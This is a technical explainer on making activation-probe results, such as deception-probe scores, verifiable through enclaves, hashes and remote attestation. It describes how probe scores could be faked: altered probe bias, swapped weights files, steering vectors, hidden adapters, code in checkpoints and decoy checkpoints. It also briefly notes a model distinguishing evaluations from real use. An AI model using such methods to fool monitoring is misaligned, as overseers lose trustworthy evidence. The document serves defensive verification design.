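# Certifying activation-probe results with a hardware enclave

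## What a probe certificate claims

An activation probe is a small classifier that detects a property of a language model's processing, such as whether the model is lying, from the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Developers train probes to monitor their own models. A probe certificate is a signed record that ties one probe result to the exact model, probe and input that produced it, backed by a signed statement from the hardware that ran the computation. The reporter, usually the developer, runs the model and publishes the result. The verifier, who may be an auditor, a regulator or a customer, has to decide whether to believe it.

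### From a forward pass to a score

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers transforms these lists in sequence, mostly by multiplying them by matrices of weights, which are numbers fixed by training. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. The white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. A checkpoint is the exact set of weights of one version of a model, and activations are the lists of numbers that pass between its layers.

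The simplest probe is linear. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, credit the idea to Alain and Bengio in 2016. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define it as a logistic regression on the residual stream (the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its contribution) at a single layer and token. To train one for deception, a researcher runs the model on examples labelled honest or deceptive, records the activation h for each, and fits a list of weights w and a single number b so that the score

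s = sigmoid(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for the deceptive examples and near 0 for the honest ones. Here w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The number before squeezing is the logit.

A toy case makes the arithmetic plain. Let the activation have four entries instead of thousands, with h = (1, 0.5, 0.8, 3), and let the probe be w = (0.5, −1, 2, 0) with b = −1. Then

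w·h = 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 3 = 1.6

so the logit is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 and the score is about 0.65. The fourth activation is the largest, but its weight is zero and it has no effect on the score. With a threshold of 0.5, this probe would flag the input.

Kramár and colleagues point out that a probe adds almost no computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. Google DeepMind has put activation probes into its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes used in practice have more settings than the toy one. The linear probe of Kramár and colleagues averages w·h over every token in the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead read one token near the end, average the probes of several layers, and often append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" with a ready-made answer. The final score is then the difference between the probe's scores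 after "Yes" and after "No". An exact description of a probe therefore includes the layer, the token position and the rule for combining scores, and any appended text is part of the input.

### What a bare number leaves open

Suppose the toy probe gives 0.65 on some prompt and the reporter would prefer a score below the threshold. The reporter could get 0.20 instead in several ways. They could just write down 0.20. They could change the probe by lowering b from −1 to −3, which brings the logit to −1.4. They could run a different checkpoint, in which the third activation is −0.2 instead of 0.8. Or they could give the original checkpoint a milder prompt, which might produce that same activation. Readers can't tell from the published score which of these happened. The reporter could also use the wrong probe, checkpoint or prompt by accident, for example because a file was mislabelled.

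Publishing h alongside the score would let anyone redo the multiplication, but they would have no more evidence for the four numbers in h than they had for the score alone.

Developers publish claims about the internals of closed models. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, for example, reported that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. If the model's weights were open, a sceptical reader could download the checkpoint, run it on the same inputs and inspect its activations. Customers of a closed model can only send prompts and receive text, and they have to trust the company about which checkpoint produced it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sorts outside access into levels and places access to hidden activations at the "grey-box" level, above the "black-box" access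 that most external assessments are limited to.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) gives the risk of leaking weights or architecture as the main reason developers are reluctant to grant more access, and adds that even the size of the weights can be sensitive. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells enclave hosting, so they have an interest in this explanation, though it is hard to dispute. Some evaluators do get direct access to weights for high-stakes work that includes activation probing, but they are hardly outsiders. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), they have deep relationships with the developer, for instance working as its employees.

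Even a verifier who held the weights could not always repeat the result. Language models usually pick each output token partly at random, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that a third party who reruns a model on the recorded input will not reproduce the output. This matters little for a probe that reads a fixed prompt, because a forward pass involves no random choice. But when the probe reads text that the model has just written, the record has to contain that text.

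### Hashes, signatures, enclaves and attestation

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) applies the hash function SHA-256, which returns 256 bits, to model weights. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing b from −1 to −3 in the file that stores the toy probe would give an unrelated one. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A reporter can therefore publish a checkpoint's hash without revealing the weights, and cannot later claim that the hash belongs to a different checkpoint, but the hash is not evidence that anyone ever ran the file.

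The holder of a private key can use it to compute a digital signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the message. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. The verifier learns whose key it is from a key certificate, in which a party the verifier already trusts has signed the public key. Several such certificates can form a chain. A signature establishes where a message came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. It does not establish that the message is true, so a reporter can sign either 0.20 or 0.65, regardless of which is correct.

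An enclave, usually called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is an environment that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its memory by software. According to Trask and colleagues, the chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in working memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that breakpoints, traces and similar debugging features are turned off inside the enclave, so the operator can't use them to watch or change a computation. Cloud customers mostly use enclaves to keep their data from the company that owns the servers. A probe certificate uses an enclave to keep out the reporter, who owns or rents the machine and would otherwise control everything on it.

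Some enclaves, such as Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protect a single process (one running application). Others, such as Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, called a confidential virtual machine. Gloria Z (2026) says in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that convenience drove the shift from process enclaves to confidential virtual machines, because early process enclaves had little memory and needed purpose-built software, while a confidential virtual machine runs ordinary programs.

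This convenience puts the operating system inside the boundary, and so adds it to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. Trask and colleagues warn that if the operating system accepts remote logins, an administrator could log in and change the code after the hardware has attested to it. The design in *EnclaveX* (2026) addresses this threat by protecting individual applications from administrators who have access to the confidential virtual machine around them.

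Amazon's Nitro Enclaves also protect a virtual machine, but the isolation depends on Amazon's own hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, and the chain of key certificates ends at Amazon instead of at Intel or AMD. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built their system on Nitro and say they trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. This is reasonable for most reporters, but if Amazon were the reporter, the verifier would again have to take the reporter's word.

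Remote attestation lets a distant verifier find out what program an enclave is running. As the enclave loads its software, the hardware records a hash of it, the measurement. A key that the manufacturer has certified then signs the measurement, and the signed statement is a quote. Duddu and He write the basic form as

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

where sk is the hardware's protected signing key and the nonce is a random value that the verifier has just chosen. Nobody could have known the nonce beforehand, so a quote that contains it cannot be an old one replayed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the checks on the verifier's side: the signature must be valid under the manufacturer's chain, the measurement must match one that the verifier trusts (its reference value), and the nonce must be fresh.

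*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes that ordinary attestation certifies what software is installed but does not guarantee what the device goes on to compute. To certify results as well, designers use the report data, a few bytes in the quote that the enclave's own program fills in. Jin and colleagues have the program put a hash of the input and the response there. The program can also use those bytes to authenticate an enclave-held key, which is a signing key generated inside the enclave whose private half never leaves it. It can then sign any number of results with that key.

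### The certificate as an argument

*KNOX* (2026), a design for supervising generative models with protected hardware, describes every attestation under the same headings: the values it binds, the computation, the signed statement, and what a verifier may conclude once the signature checks out. For a probe certificate the bound values are the checkpoint, the probe, the input and the score. The computation is a forward pass followed by the probe, and the signed statement is the record together with its quote. What the verifier may conclude needs more care, since a valid signature yields the conclusion only with the help of several premises:

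1. The quote comes from genuine, uncompromised hardware.
2. The measurement in the quote identifies a program that the verifier has reason to trust.
3. That program hashes the weights and the probe that it actually runs.
4. The signing key exists only inside that enclave and signs the whole record.
5. The accelerator that does the arithmetic is inside the protected boundary.

Therefore, this probe gave this score for this checkpoint on this input.

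The argument also assumes that nobody can forge signatures or find two files with the same hash, which is as safe as any assumption in computer security. The five numbered premises are less safe. Any one of them can fail while the other four hold, and a false record then passes every check.

Anyone with a chip's leaked secret key can sign a quote for an enclave that never existed, with the right measurement and a score of their choosing. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that enclaves do not remove the need for trust altogether. They describe a situation in which the company running the machine and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee. How independent those parties are depends on the deployment. In Trask and colleagues' pilot, an evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on Google's cloud, Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, which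 the researchers acknowledge increases the trust placed in Google.

Genuine hardware will also measure a program that fakes its results, such as one that prints 0.20 for every input. The verifier can conclude from the measurement that some fixed program ran. To learn which program it was and whether it is sound, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces that measurement. This can be difficult when the code is proprietary. The Gemini pilot relied on proprietary code that the evaluators could not fully inspect, a limitation that AVERI, the evaluating organisation, knew about and accepted.

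A program written in good faith can also hash the wrong file. If it hashes one weights file and loads another, the certificate names a checkpoint that was not used to produce the result. The quote does not reveal the mistake, because the measurement ordinarily covers the program, and the weights are loaded afterwards. Some published demonstrations do not hash the weights at all. The feasibility experiment in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* used a placeholder instead of the hash of a real model file, so it showed that an outcome can be bound to the state of a platform but showed nothing about the model.

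The signature can fail in two ways. First, if a copy of the private key exists outside the enclave, the reporter can sign anything. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a protocol for running whole safety benchmarks in enclaves, guards against this by having the enclave attest that its public key was generated inside a trusted image. Second, the signature can cover too little. Jin and colleagues allow a version of their scheme that binds only the response, for cases where binding the input is unnecessary. A probe certificate must bind the input too, because otherwise the reporter could earn a low score on a harmless prompt and attach it to a dangerous one. With the full binding in place, verification caught all of their simulated attacks: altered program code in 10 of 10 trials, and an altered byte of the quote or an altered response in 100 of 100 each. These attacks tested only the binding, not the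 underlying hardware.

The last premise concerns the graphics processor, which does most of a large model's arithmetic and is physically separate from the main processor. Suppose a program in a protected virtual machine hashes the right weights but sends them to a graphics processor that the reporter controls. If the reporter makes it return −0.2 for the third activation instead of 0.8, the probe computes 0.20 and the enclave still signs the result. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the remedy on current machines, which is to encrypt the link between the two processors and give the verifier both a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a separate attestation report for the graphics processor.

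The premises deliberately omit freshness because a certificate from last year, replayed today, is still true of last year's run. The nonce matters when the verifier wants an answer to its own question or wants to know that the reporter can still produce the result.

The certificate's conclusion is only that this probe gave 0.65. To conclude that the model was deceiving its user, a verifier also needs the premise that the score tracks deception on inputs of this kind. A general claim about the model's conduct requires still more, including some reason to think that the reporter did not choose inputs to suit itself and that customers are using the same checkpoint. Similarly, the system built by Jin and colleagues proves that a safety filter ran, but one of the filters they tried, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content in their tests, and they caution against advertising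 the proof as a proof of safety.

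## Hashing the checkpoint inside the measured program

A probe certificate identifies the checkpoint by its hash. The hash is evidence about the score only if the program in the enclave computed the hash from the same weights it then ran. The hardware's measurement alone does not ensure this.

### What the hardware measures at launch

Intel SGX builds a process enclave one page of memory at a time and hashes the content, position and permissions of each page into a value called MRENCLAVE. This value is fixed once the enclave is built. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a certification service in which the provider compares MRENCLAVE with the expected value before uploading any service code to the enclave.

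Confidential virtual machines boot in stages, so one hash at the start covers less of them. When Intel TDX creates a virtual machine, it hashes the initial memory, in practice the firmware, into a register called MRTD. The boot software then hashes each later stage into one of four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. Software cannot overwrite a runtime register. It can only extend it:

R_new = Hash(R_old ‖ Hash(x))

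where x is the next item and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every item and on their order. A verifier who receives a log of the items can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the quote.

| Platform | Measured at launch | Room for later items |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | MRENCLAVE: the application's pages as loaded | none |
| Intel TDX | MRTD: initial memory, in practice the firmware | RTMR0–3: boot settings, kernel, and anything the software adds |
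| AMD SEV-SNP | launch measurement: initial memory, meaning the firmware and often hashes of the kernel and its settings | registers of a virtual security chip, if the platform provides one |
| Amazon Nitro | PCR0 to PCR2: the whole image, the kernel, the application | further PCRs that the program can extend |

A platform configuration register (PCR) follows the same extension rule. Commercial services expose these values. For example, Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for an enclave-hosted model service, lists the SEV-SNP and TDX measurements among the details customers can inspect.

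The launch values don't normally cover the weights. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*, the processor does not measure them because the machine loads them from disk after it has booted. This is mostly for convenience. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) packed their application and the files it needs into a read-only image that the boot process measures, but their model had only 0.6 billion weights, stored at four bits each. Their image is also stored inside the initial RAM disk, a file system that the machine holds in memory while it boots, and an image of hundreds of gigabytes would be very awkward to keep there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a design whose measurement covers either the weights or "a verifiable pointer to sealed weights".

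With a large model, the verifier has to reason in two steps. The quote shows which program the enclave loaded, and that program's source code shows that it hashes whatever it loads as weights and writes the hash into the record. So if the record contains the hash H, the weights in that run hashed to H. Extending a runtime register with the weights' hash does not remove the second step, because the program still computes the hash and controls what gets added to the register.

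### Loading and hashing the same bytes

The loading routine can be short:

1. Read each weights file into protected memory once.
2. Hash the bytes in memory.
3. Build the model from those bytes, without opening the file again.
4. Do the same for every other file that affects the score.
5. Sign nothing until all the hashes are complete.

Li and colleagues built such a loader and state its condition as two equations. For a file with content b and approved hash h_b, Hash(b) must equal h_b, and the bytes that reach the inference software must equal b. Their program reads the file into memory, checks it, and builds the model's tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) directly from the checked bytes, without ever giving the inference software a file path to open.

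Their loader needs an approved hash because it must reject unapproved models. A program that produces probe certificates doesn't need one, because it can load any checkpoint, report the hash, and let the verifier decide whether the checkpoint is the right one. The main processor also doesn't have to hold the whole model at once. It can hash the model one piece at a time, passing each piece to the graphics processor and then discarding it, provided the graphics processor is also inside the protected boundary.

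Step 4 covers several files and settings because they can affect the probe's score. The probe file must describe the probe completely, since changing b alone can move a score across the threshold. Different tokenizers can split the same text into different tokens, as Li and colleagues point out. The prompt template is the fixed text that the developer wraps around each prompt, and an extra sentence in it could change every activation. Numerical precision always affects the score. Generation settings, such as how randomly the model picks its next token, affect it when the probe reads text that the model has just written.

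A manifest, which is a list of file names and their hashes, makes this manageable because its hash fixes every file listed. Li and colleagues' loader also requires the files it finds to match the names in the manifest exactly, so nobody can slip in an extra file.

### One hash, a tree, or a verified disk

The simplest option is to run SHA-256 once over all the weights. Duddu and He hash the base model and its adapter (a small set of extra weights) together at startup and reuse the result for every later query. A single hash is easy to specify, but it cannot be used to check any part of the weights separately. It also depends on the file layout, so saving the same tensors in a different order changes the hash even though the model is the same.

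A Merkle tree hashes the parts separately and then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, the root. With four tensors whose hashes are L1 to L4,

root = Hash(Hash(L1, L2), Hash(L3, L4))

To show that the third tensor belongs to the checkpoint, the developer reveals it along with L4 and Hash(L1, L2), and anyone can recompute the root. A developer could use this to show that two versions of a model share most of their layers. Each leaf should be a hash of the tensor's name and shape as well as its numbers. Otherwise the tree would not record where each matrix belongs, and a program could put the right matrices in the wrong layers. To prevent this, *VRMaaS* (2026), a scheme for proving the outputs of a private scoring model, builds each weight's identifier from a hash of the model's ID, the layer, the tensor's role and its shape.

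Merkle proofs can be slow to verify. *TensorCommitments* (2026) compares Merkle trees with trees that use algebraic commitments instead of hashes. The Merkle tree was the fastest to build, but verification took about 17 seconds, against 12 milliseconds for the paper's own design. Much of this gap arises because the Merkle tree had 64 branches at every node, so a proof had to include 63 neighbouring hashes per level. Slow verification affects only someone who checks individual entries. The verifier of a probe certificate just compares one root with another, so fast construction matters more.

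The remaining option puts the check into the operating system. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes Modelwrap, an open-source tool that packs a checkpoint into a read-only disk image and builds a Merkle tree over its 4-kilobyte blocks. Each block has a 32-byte hash, so the tree adds a little under one per cent to the image. In Tinfoil's deployment, the processor measures the settings passed to the kernel at boot, including the hash of a configuration file that contains the root hash of the weights. The boot software checks the configuration file against its hash before mounting the disk. dm-verity, a Linux kernel component, then hashes each block as it is read from the disk, follows the tree up to the root, and returns an error if anything differs.

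The measured configuration commits the machine to particular weights before it reads any of them. The inference server needs no changes, and it does not matter if the server opens a file twice. But each new checkpoint changes the measurement, so the verifier needs a new reference value. Akkus and Rimac object to measuring service software this way because somebody has to check and distribute new values every time the code changes. When a developer probes fifty checkpoints from one training run, a program that hashes at load time is more practical because one reference value covers all fifty. The disk image is the better choice when the inference server is too complicated for anyone to confirm, by reading its code, that it loads each file only once.

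### The cost for 744 billion weights

A model with 744 billion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies 744 gigabytes. Duddu and He took 58.4 seconds to measure Ministral-8B and 65.1 seconds for gemma-2-9b, which have roughly 8 and 9 billion weights. If each weight took up two bytes, as is usual for such models, they hashed about 16 and 18 gigabytes, or around 0.275 gigabytes per second. At that speed,

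744 / 0.275 ≈ 2,700 seconds

which is 45 minutes. This is probably pessimistic. Their measurement code is in Python, and the time may include copying tensors as well as hashing them.

More processor cores do not speed up a single SHA-256 computation, because the function works through the data 64 bytes at a time and each step needs the result of the one before. With a tree, different cores can hash different parts. If S is the size of the checkpoint, n the number of cores, r the hashing speed of one core and d the speed at which the disks deliver data, the time is roughly

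T = S / min(n × r, d)

If hashing scaled perfectly across the 32 virtual processors in Duddu and He's virtual machine, it would run at 8.8 gigabytes per second and finish in about 85 seconds. If the disks deliver only 5 gigabytes per second, the job takes about two and a half minutes, and adding processors doesn't shorten it. The program has to read the weights anyway, so in that case hashing adds little to the loading time. The graphics processor can also do the hashing. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split large tensors into chunks, hash the chunks in parallel on the graphics processor and combine the results.

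Modelwrap does most of its work in advance. Tinfoil measured 13 minutes and 25 seconds to build the image for a 554-gigabyte model, most of it spent writing the image and computing hashes. At that rate, a 744-gigabyte checkpoint would take 18 minutes, and the image only has to be built once per checkpoint. Reading the model from a fast disk takes about 80 per cent longer with the checks than without them, so a three-minute load would take nearly five and a half minutes. Once the weights are in the graphics processor's memory, the checks add no further delay.

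Even the longest of these times is tolerable, because a program hashes the model once and can then score any number of inputs. A 45-minute hash adds about a quarter of a second per prompt over 10,000 prompts.

### Changes that the hash can miss

The measured program must compute the hash it records from the checkpoint bytes it loads. If it instead copies the hash from a settings file, the quote is still genuine and the measurement still matches, but the record identifies whichever checkpoint the operator entered. The certificate is then false if the operator entered the wrong one.

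An operator may still supply an expected hash, as long as something enforces it. In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave compares the loaded model's hash with the expected one and aborts if they differ. Modelwrap's root hash is also a setting, but the kernel checks every block against it and the measurement covers it. Li and colleagues tested a related attack, in which an altered program still reported its old identifier. The measurement revealed the change, and the verifiers sent the program neither a key nor any input. Measurement catches a substituted program, but it would not catch an approved program that copies its settings into the record. A verifier can discover that copying only by reading the source code.

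An inference library typically expects a file path, so a careless program hashes the checkpoint file and then passes its path to the library, which opens the file a second time. If the host controls the disk, it can swap the file between the two reads, and the certificate will then contain the hash of the original file even though the program ran different weights.

Li and colleagues tested this swap on real TDX hardware by replacing the base model's weights file after the hash check had succeeded. All 180 outputs changed when the library loaded the model by path, but none changed when the program built the model from the bytes it had already checked. When they swapped the file before the check, both kinds of loader rejected it in all 24 processes. They performed the swap themselves in an environment where the file was deliberately writable, so the experiment demonstrates the flaw and its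 fix but does not measure how often real systems are exposed.

The flaw can also occur in a program that seems to open the file only once. Many loaders use memory mapping, which makes a file on disk look like ordinary memory and fetches each part only when the program touches it. Hashing a mapped file and then running the model can therefore read the disk twice. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for training datasets too large for protected memory by measuring each record when it is used, since the host can alter external storage at any time. To avoid the flaw with weights, the program can copy the bytes into protected memory and use only that copy, or the kernel can verify every read. Li and colleagues found that a read-only image also sufficed. With one in place, loading by path gave the same outputs as loading from checked bytes in all 144 comparisons.

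**Somebody adds an adapter or a steering vector.** The most common kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

W' = W + (α/r) × BA

Here r is the rank, which sets the size of the small matrices, and α/r sets the strength of the change. In Li and colleagues' system, r was 16 and α was 32, so the strength was 2. The adapter consisted of 392 small matrices. Switching the adapter on changed the output in all 144 comparisons, and setting the strength to zero restored the base model's output every time. The base weights stayed the same throughout, so their hash did too.

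A steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that the program adds to the activations at one layer, is even smaller. In the toy example, adding v = (0, 0, −1, 0) to the activation lowers the third entry from 0.8 to −0.2 and the score from 0.65 to 0.20. The vector's single nonzero entry hides the result while the checkpoint's hash remains correct.

Such a certificate is false because it credits the checkpoint with a score it would not have produced alone. The measured program should either be unable to alter weights or activations after hashing, or hash every addition, including its strength, and list it in the record. Li and colleagues' production service takes the first approach and has no command to switch the adapter off or set its strength to zero. Their experiments needed such switches, so they used separate images, each with a measurement that needed its own approval.

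The checkpoint can contain executable code. Older PyTorch checkpoints use Python's pickle format, which can run arbitrary commands when a program opens the file. Some published models also come with their own Python files, which the loader executes to build the network. This code runs inside the enclave after the hardware has taken its measurement, so it could overwrite the score or copy the signing key.

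If the checkpoint file contains code, every hash in the record may be correct even though the score is invented. Someone could find the code in an open model by inspecting the file, but for a closed model the verifier has only the hash, which does not reveal whether the file contains code. *Attestable Audits* runs the model in a sandbox, a restricted environment inside the enclave. The sandbox can keep such code away from the signing key, but it cannot stop the code from producing false activations, which the probe would then score. The program should therefore accept only file formats that hold nothing but numbers, such as safetensors, and the code that defines the network should be part of the measured program. Some formats fall between data and code. The one that Li and colleagues use has a separate file describing the sequence of operations, which a verifier should treat as code even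 though it is formally data.

**The program quantizes the model.** Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory. This case is less clear-cut than the others. If the reporter quantizes the model beforehand and the program hashes the bytes it loads, the record correctly identifies the quantized file. If the program hashes the original weights and then rounds them, the hash correctly identifies their source, but the score belongs to the rounded model. A certificate that attributes the score to the original checkpoint without qualification is then false.

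The difference can show up in a model's output. Li and colleagues ran the same model and adapter with 16-bit base weights on a GPU and with 4-bit base weights on a CPU. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62 and 60 per cent, but the text outputs were identical for only 310 of 400 inputs. The hardware and software also differed, so rounding may not explain all 90 mismatches. Such differences could easily move a probe score across a nearby threshold.

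The program should hash the weights in the form it runs. If it rounds them itself, the record should include that fact and the rounding method. If a verifier knows only the hash of the original weights, a separate attested step can link it to the hash of the weights the program runs, as in *Attestable Audits*.

### From a hash to a model's name

Even if all these rules hold and the verifier accepts that a checkpoint with hash H gave the score, the verifier still needs to know whether H is the hash of the model that the developer sells under a particular name. For an open model, anyone can check this by downloading the published version, hashing it the same way and comparing the hashes. Modelwrap makes this easier by starting from one exact version in a public repository and arranging the files in a standard layout, so everyone who repeats the process gets the same root hash.

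Only the developer of a closed model can tell which model a hash belongs to. In the clean-room audits that Tinfoil hosts, the developer brings the weights and the auditor brings the evaluation. The weights never leave the enclave, so the auditor never has a copy to hash. Outsiders can still compare hashes across certificates. Two certificates with the same hash concern the same checkpoint, and a customer who sees that hash again next month knows that the weights have not changed.

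Published designs mostly take this step for granted. Jin, Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider publishes a trustworthy hash of its base model. In the system of Chantasantitam and colleagues, the verifier gets reference values from a trusted authority, but for a closed checkpoint that authority would itself depend on the developer unless it had examined the weights. Akkus and Rimac describe the same difficulty with confidential software, where users have to take the provider's word for the expected measurement. They suggest certifying the software's build process. A developer could similarly certify the training run that produced a checkpoint, but this would still not show which product uses the checkpoint.

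The developer's word is more credible if given early and in public. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a signed manifest of approved hashes in a transparency log, a public record to which entries can be added but not removed. A developer who registers a hash on the day of release cannot wait for the probe results and then name a better-behaved checkpoint, but could still register a decoy from the start. The paper also warns of a conflict of interest when a system's operator keeps its manifest, and favours an independent custodian. A custodian can prevent later edits but is no better able than the verifier to recognise a decoy.

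Customers would have stronger evidence that the model name they pay for corresponds to H if the service they use also ran in enclaves and reported the hash of the weights it had loaded. Tinfoil already offers this for the models it hosts. If a service doesn't, a verifier could send the same prompts to the public service and to the enclave and compare the answers. This is a weak test, since Li and colleagues' two versions of one model disagreed on 90 of 400 inputs, and a decoy could be closely related to the real model.

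A model name can correspond to several hashes, because a developer may update the model several times without renaming it. A useful log would therefore list every checkpoint served under a name, with dates. A developer could also make an unfavourable certificate no longer apply by changing the last bit of a single weight, which produces a new hash but leaves the model's behaviour almost identical.

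## The enclave-held key and the signed record

After the measured program hashes the checkpoint and computes a score, it must add a signature to the result that the reporter could not have produced alone. The choice of signing key therefore matters as much as the choice of fields in the record.

### Signing with the reporter's own key

*Geometry of Trust*, by the developer jade-codes, presents a proof of concept for measuring whether a model's activations encode particular values. The software trains linear probes, runs them on the activations that a new input produces, and signs the readings with Ed25519, a common signature scheme. Whoever runs the software holds the signing key, so that person could type in a made-up reading, such as 0.20, and sign it.

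The project relies on repetition to catch a false reading. Its measurements are deterministic, so a second party who runs the same probes on the same model and input should get identical numbers. This is a good check for an open model and needs no special hardware. With a closed model, the second party can't access the activations, and jade-codes offers only a profile of the values that the model expresses in conversation.

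Even with an open model, repeating a result would not fully verify it, because someone has to choose the corpus of labelled examples used to train the probe. The project's plan calls a probe without independent custody of that corpus "sophisticated self-certification". An enclave takes the signing key away from the reporter but does not solve this problem, since it signs the scores of good and badly trained probes alike.

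### One quote per result

An early hardware design puts each result straight into a quote. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, wanted to make model cards verifiable. A model card is a short document in which a developer states properties of a model, such as its accuracy, and readers normally have to take the developer's word for them. Their system, Laminator, runs a Python script inside an SGX enclave. The script measures a property, writes the result as a short piece of structured text, and places a hash of that text in the report data. The hardware then issues a quote. For a single inference the signed statement is

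Sign('IOAtt', h(M), h(I), h(O))

where h is a hash function, M the model, I the input and O the output. The tag 'IOAtt' names the kind of statement, so a reporter cannot pass it off as a statement of another kind. The verifier also keeps a list that matches each approved measurement to a template of what that enclave may assert. An enclave that the list approves for reporting accuracy cannot vouch for a model's fairness.

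Laminator can sign an accuracy figure in the same way, together with the hashes of the model and the test set, and an outside body can vouch for the test set. A developer could use this to certify a probe's accuracy on labelled examples. If an independent body kept those examples, this would partly address the concern about self-certification.

Producing a quote took 23 to 32 milliseconds, whatever the model. A test over thousands of examples needs only one quote, so the added time is negligible, and Laminator increased the running time by less than 0.35 per cent. The delay can be significant for a single inference. The smallest model in the experiments, with 12,290 weights, took 0.75 milliseconds per inference, and Laminator added almost 30 milliseconds.

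As a remedy, Duddu and colleagues suggested generating a key pair when the enclave starts, having the hardware attest to the public key once, and signing each result in software. A software signature took between 0.2 and 4.8 milliseconds. For the smallest model, the added time fell from 29.7 to 0.9 milliseconds. For the largest, which occupied 59 megabytes, it fell only from 127 to 102 milliseconds, because Laminator hashed the whole model again for every inference, which took 97 milliseconds. The enclave-held key therefore saves little time for a large model unless the program hashes the weights once, at startup.

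### Binding a key to a quote

The program ties its key to the hardware when it starts:

1. It draws random bits from the processor and generates a private key sk and a public key pk in protected memory.
2. It computes d = Hash(tag ‖ pk ‖ nonce), where the tag is a fixed label for this purpose and the nonce comes from the verifier.
3. It writes d into the report data and asks the hardware for a quote.
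4. It publishes pk, the nonce and the quote, and keeps sk in memory.
5. It signs every later record with sk.

The report data holds 64 bytes on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, so a 32-byte hash fits however long the public key is.

The hardware does not check what those bytes contain. A reporter could write a program that fills them with the hash of the reporter's own public key, and genuine hardware would sign the quote, but the program's measurement would not match the expected one. When the measurement does match, the verifier can learn from the source code that the program fills those bytes only with the hash of a key it has just generated, never releases the private key, and signs only records it has computed.

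A virtual machine often takes some of its randomness from the host. If the reporter supplied all of it, they could run the same key generation outside the enclave and obtain the same private key. The tag prevents a different attack. Suppose the program also offers a service that copies a caller's nonce into the report data. The reporter could compute d for a key of their own, submit it as a nonce, and receive a genuine quote with the right measurement for a key they hold. If the program always hashes the nonce together with a tag, no caller controls the bytes directly, so this attack fails.

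Both *KNOX* and the paper by Duddu and He use an enclave-held key on servers that combine Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. In *KNOX*, a signature took about 0.1 milliseconds, while the quote and the graphics processor's evidence together took 3.2 to 4.7 milliseconds. Duddu and He report 0.42 to 0.62 milliseconds for signing with the enclave-held key and 6.1 to 10.9 milliseconds per participant for hardware attestation, depending on how many participants shared it. Another experiment in their paper gives 7.2 to 8.5 milliseconds for the enclave-held key, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.42 to 0.62 figure and looks more like the time taken by hardware quotes. Vasisht Duddu is an author of all three papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, though it is unsurprising that signing is faster than hardware attestation.

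At the speeds in *KNOX*, 10,000 separate quotes would take about 40 seconds and 10,000 signatures about one second. This saving is small next to the time needed to run the model, since a single query to an 8-billion-weight model took Duddu and He 1.9 seconds. One quote per result would therefore be practical on current hardware. The enclave-held key also saves space, because a quote with its chain of key certificates takes up several kilobytes and an Ed25519 signature only 64 bytes. It also lets the verifier check the manufacturer's chain once and then check only ordinary signatures.

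A third arrangement needs no signing key in the enclave. Duddu and He hash each participant's result into a leaf of a Merkle tree and request one hardware quote over the root. For 10,000 results, each participant's Merkle proof has 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. The drawback is that nobody has evidence until the batch is finished.

### The fields of the certificate

The statement that Duddu and He sign for an inference is

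Sign('InfAtt', Hash(π, σ_in, σ_M, y), nonce)

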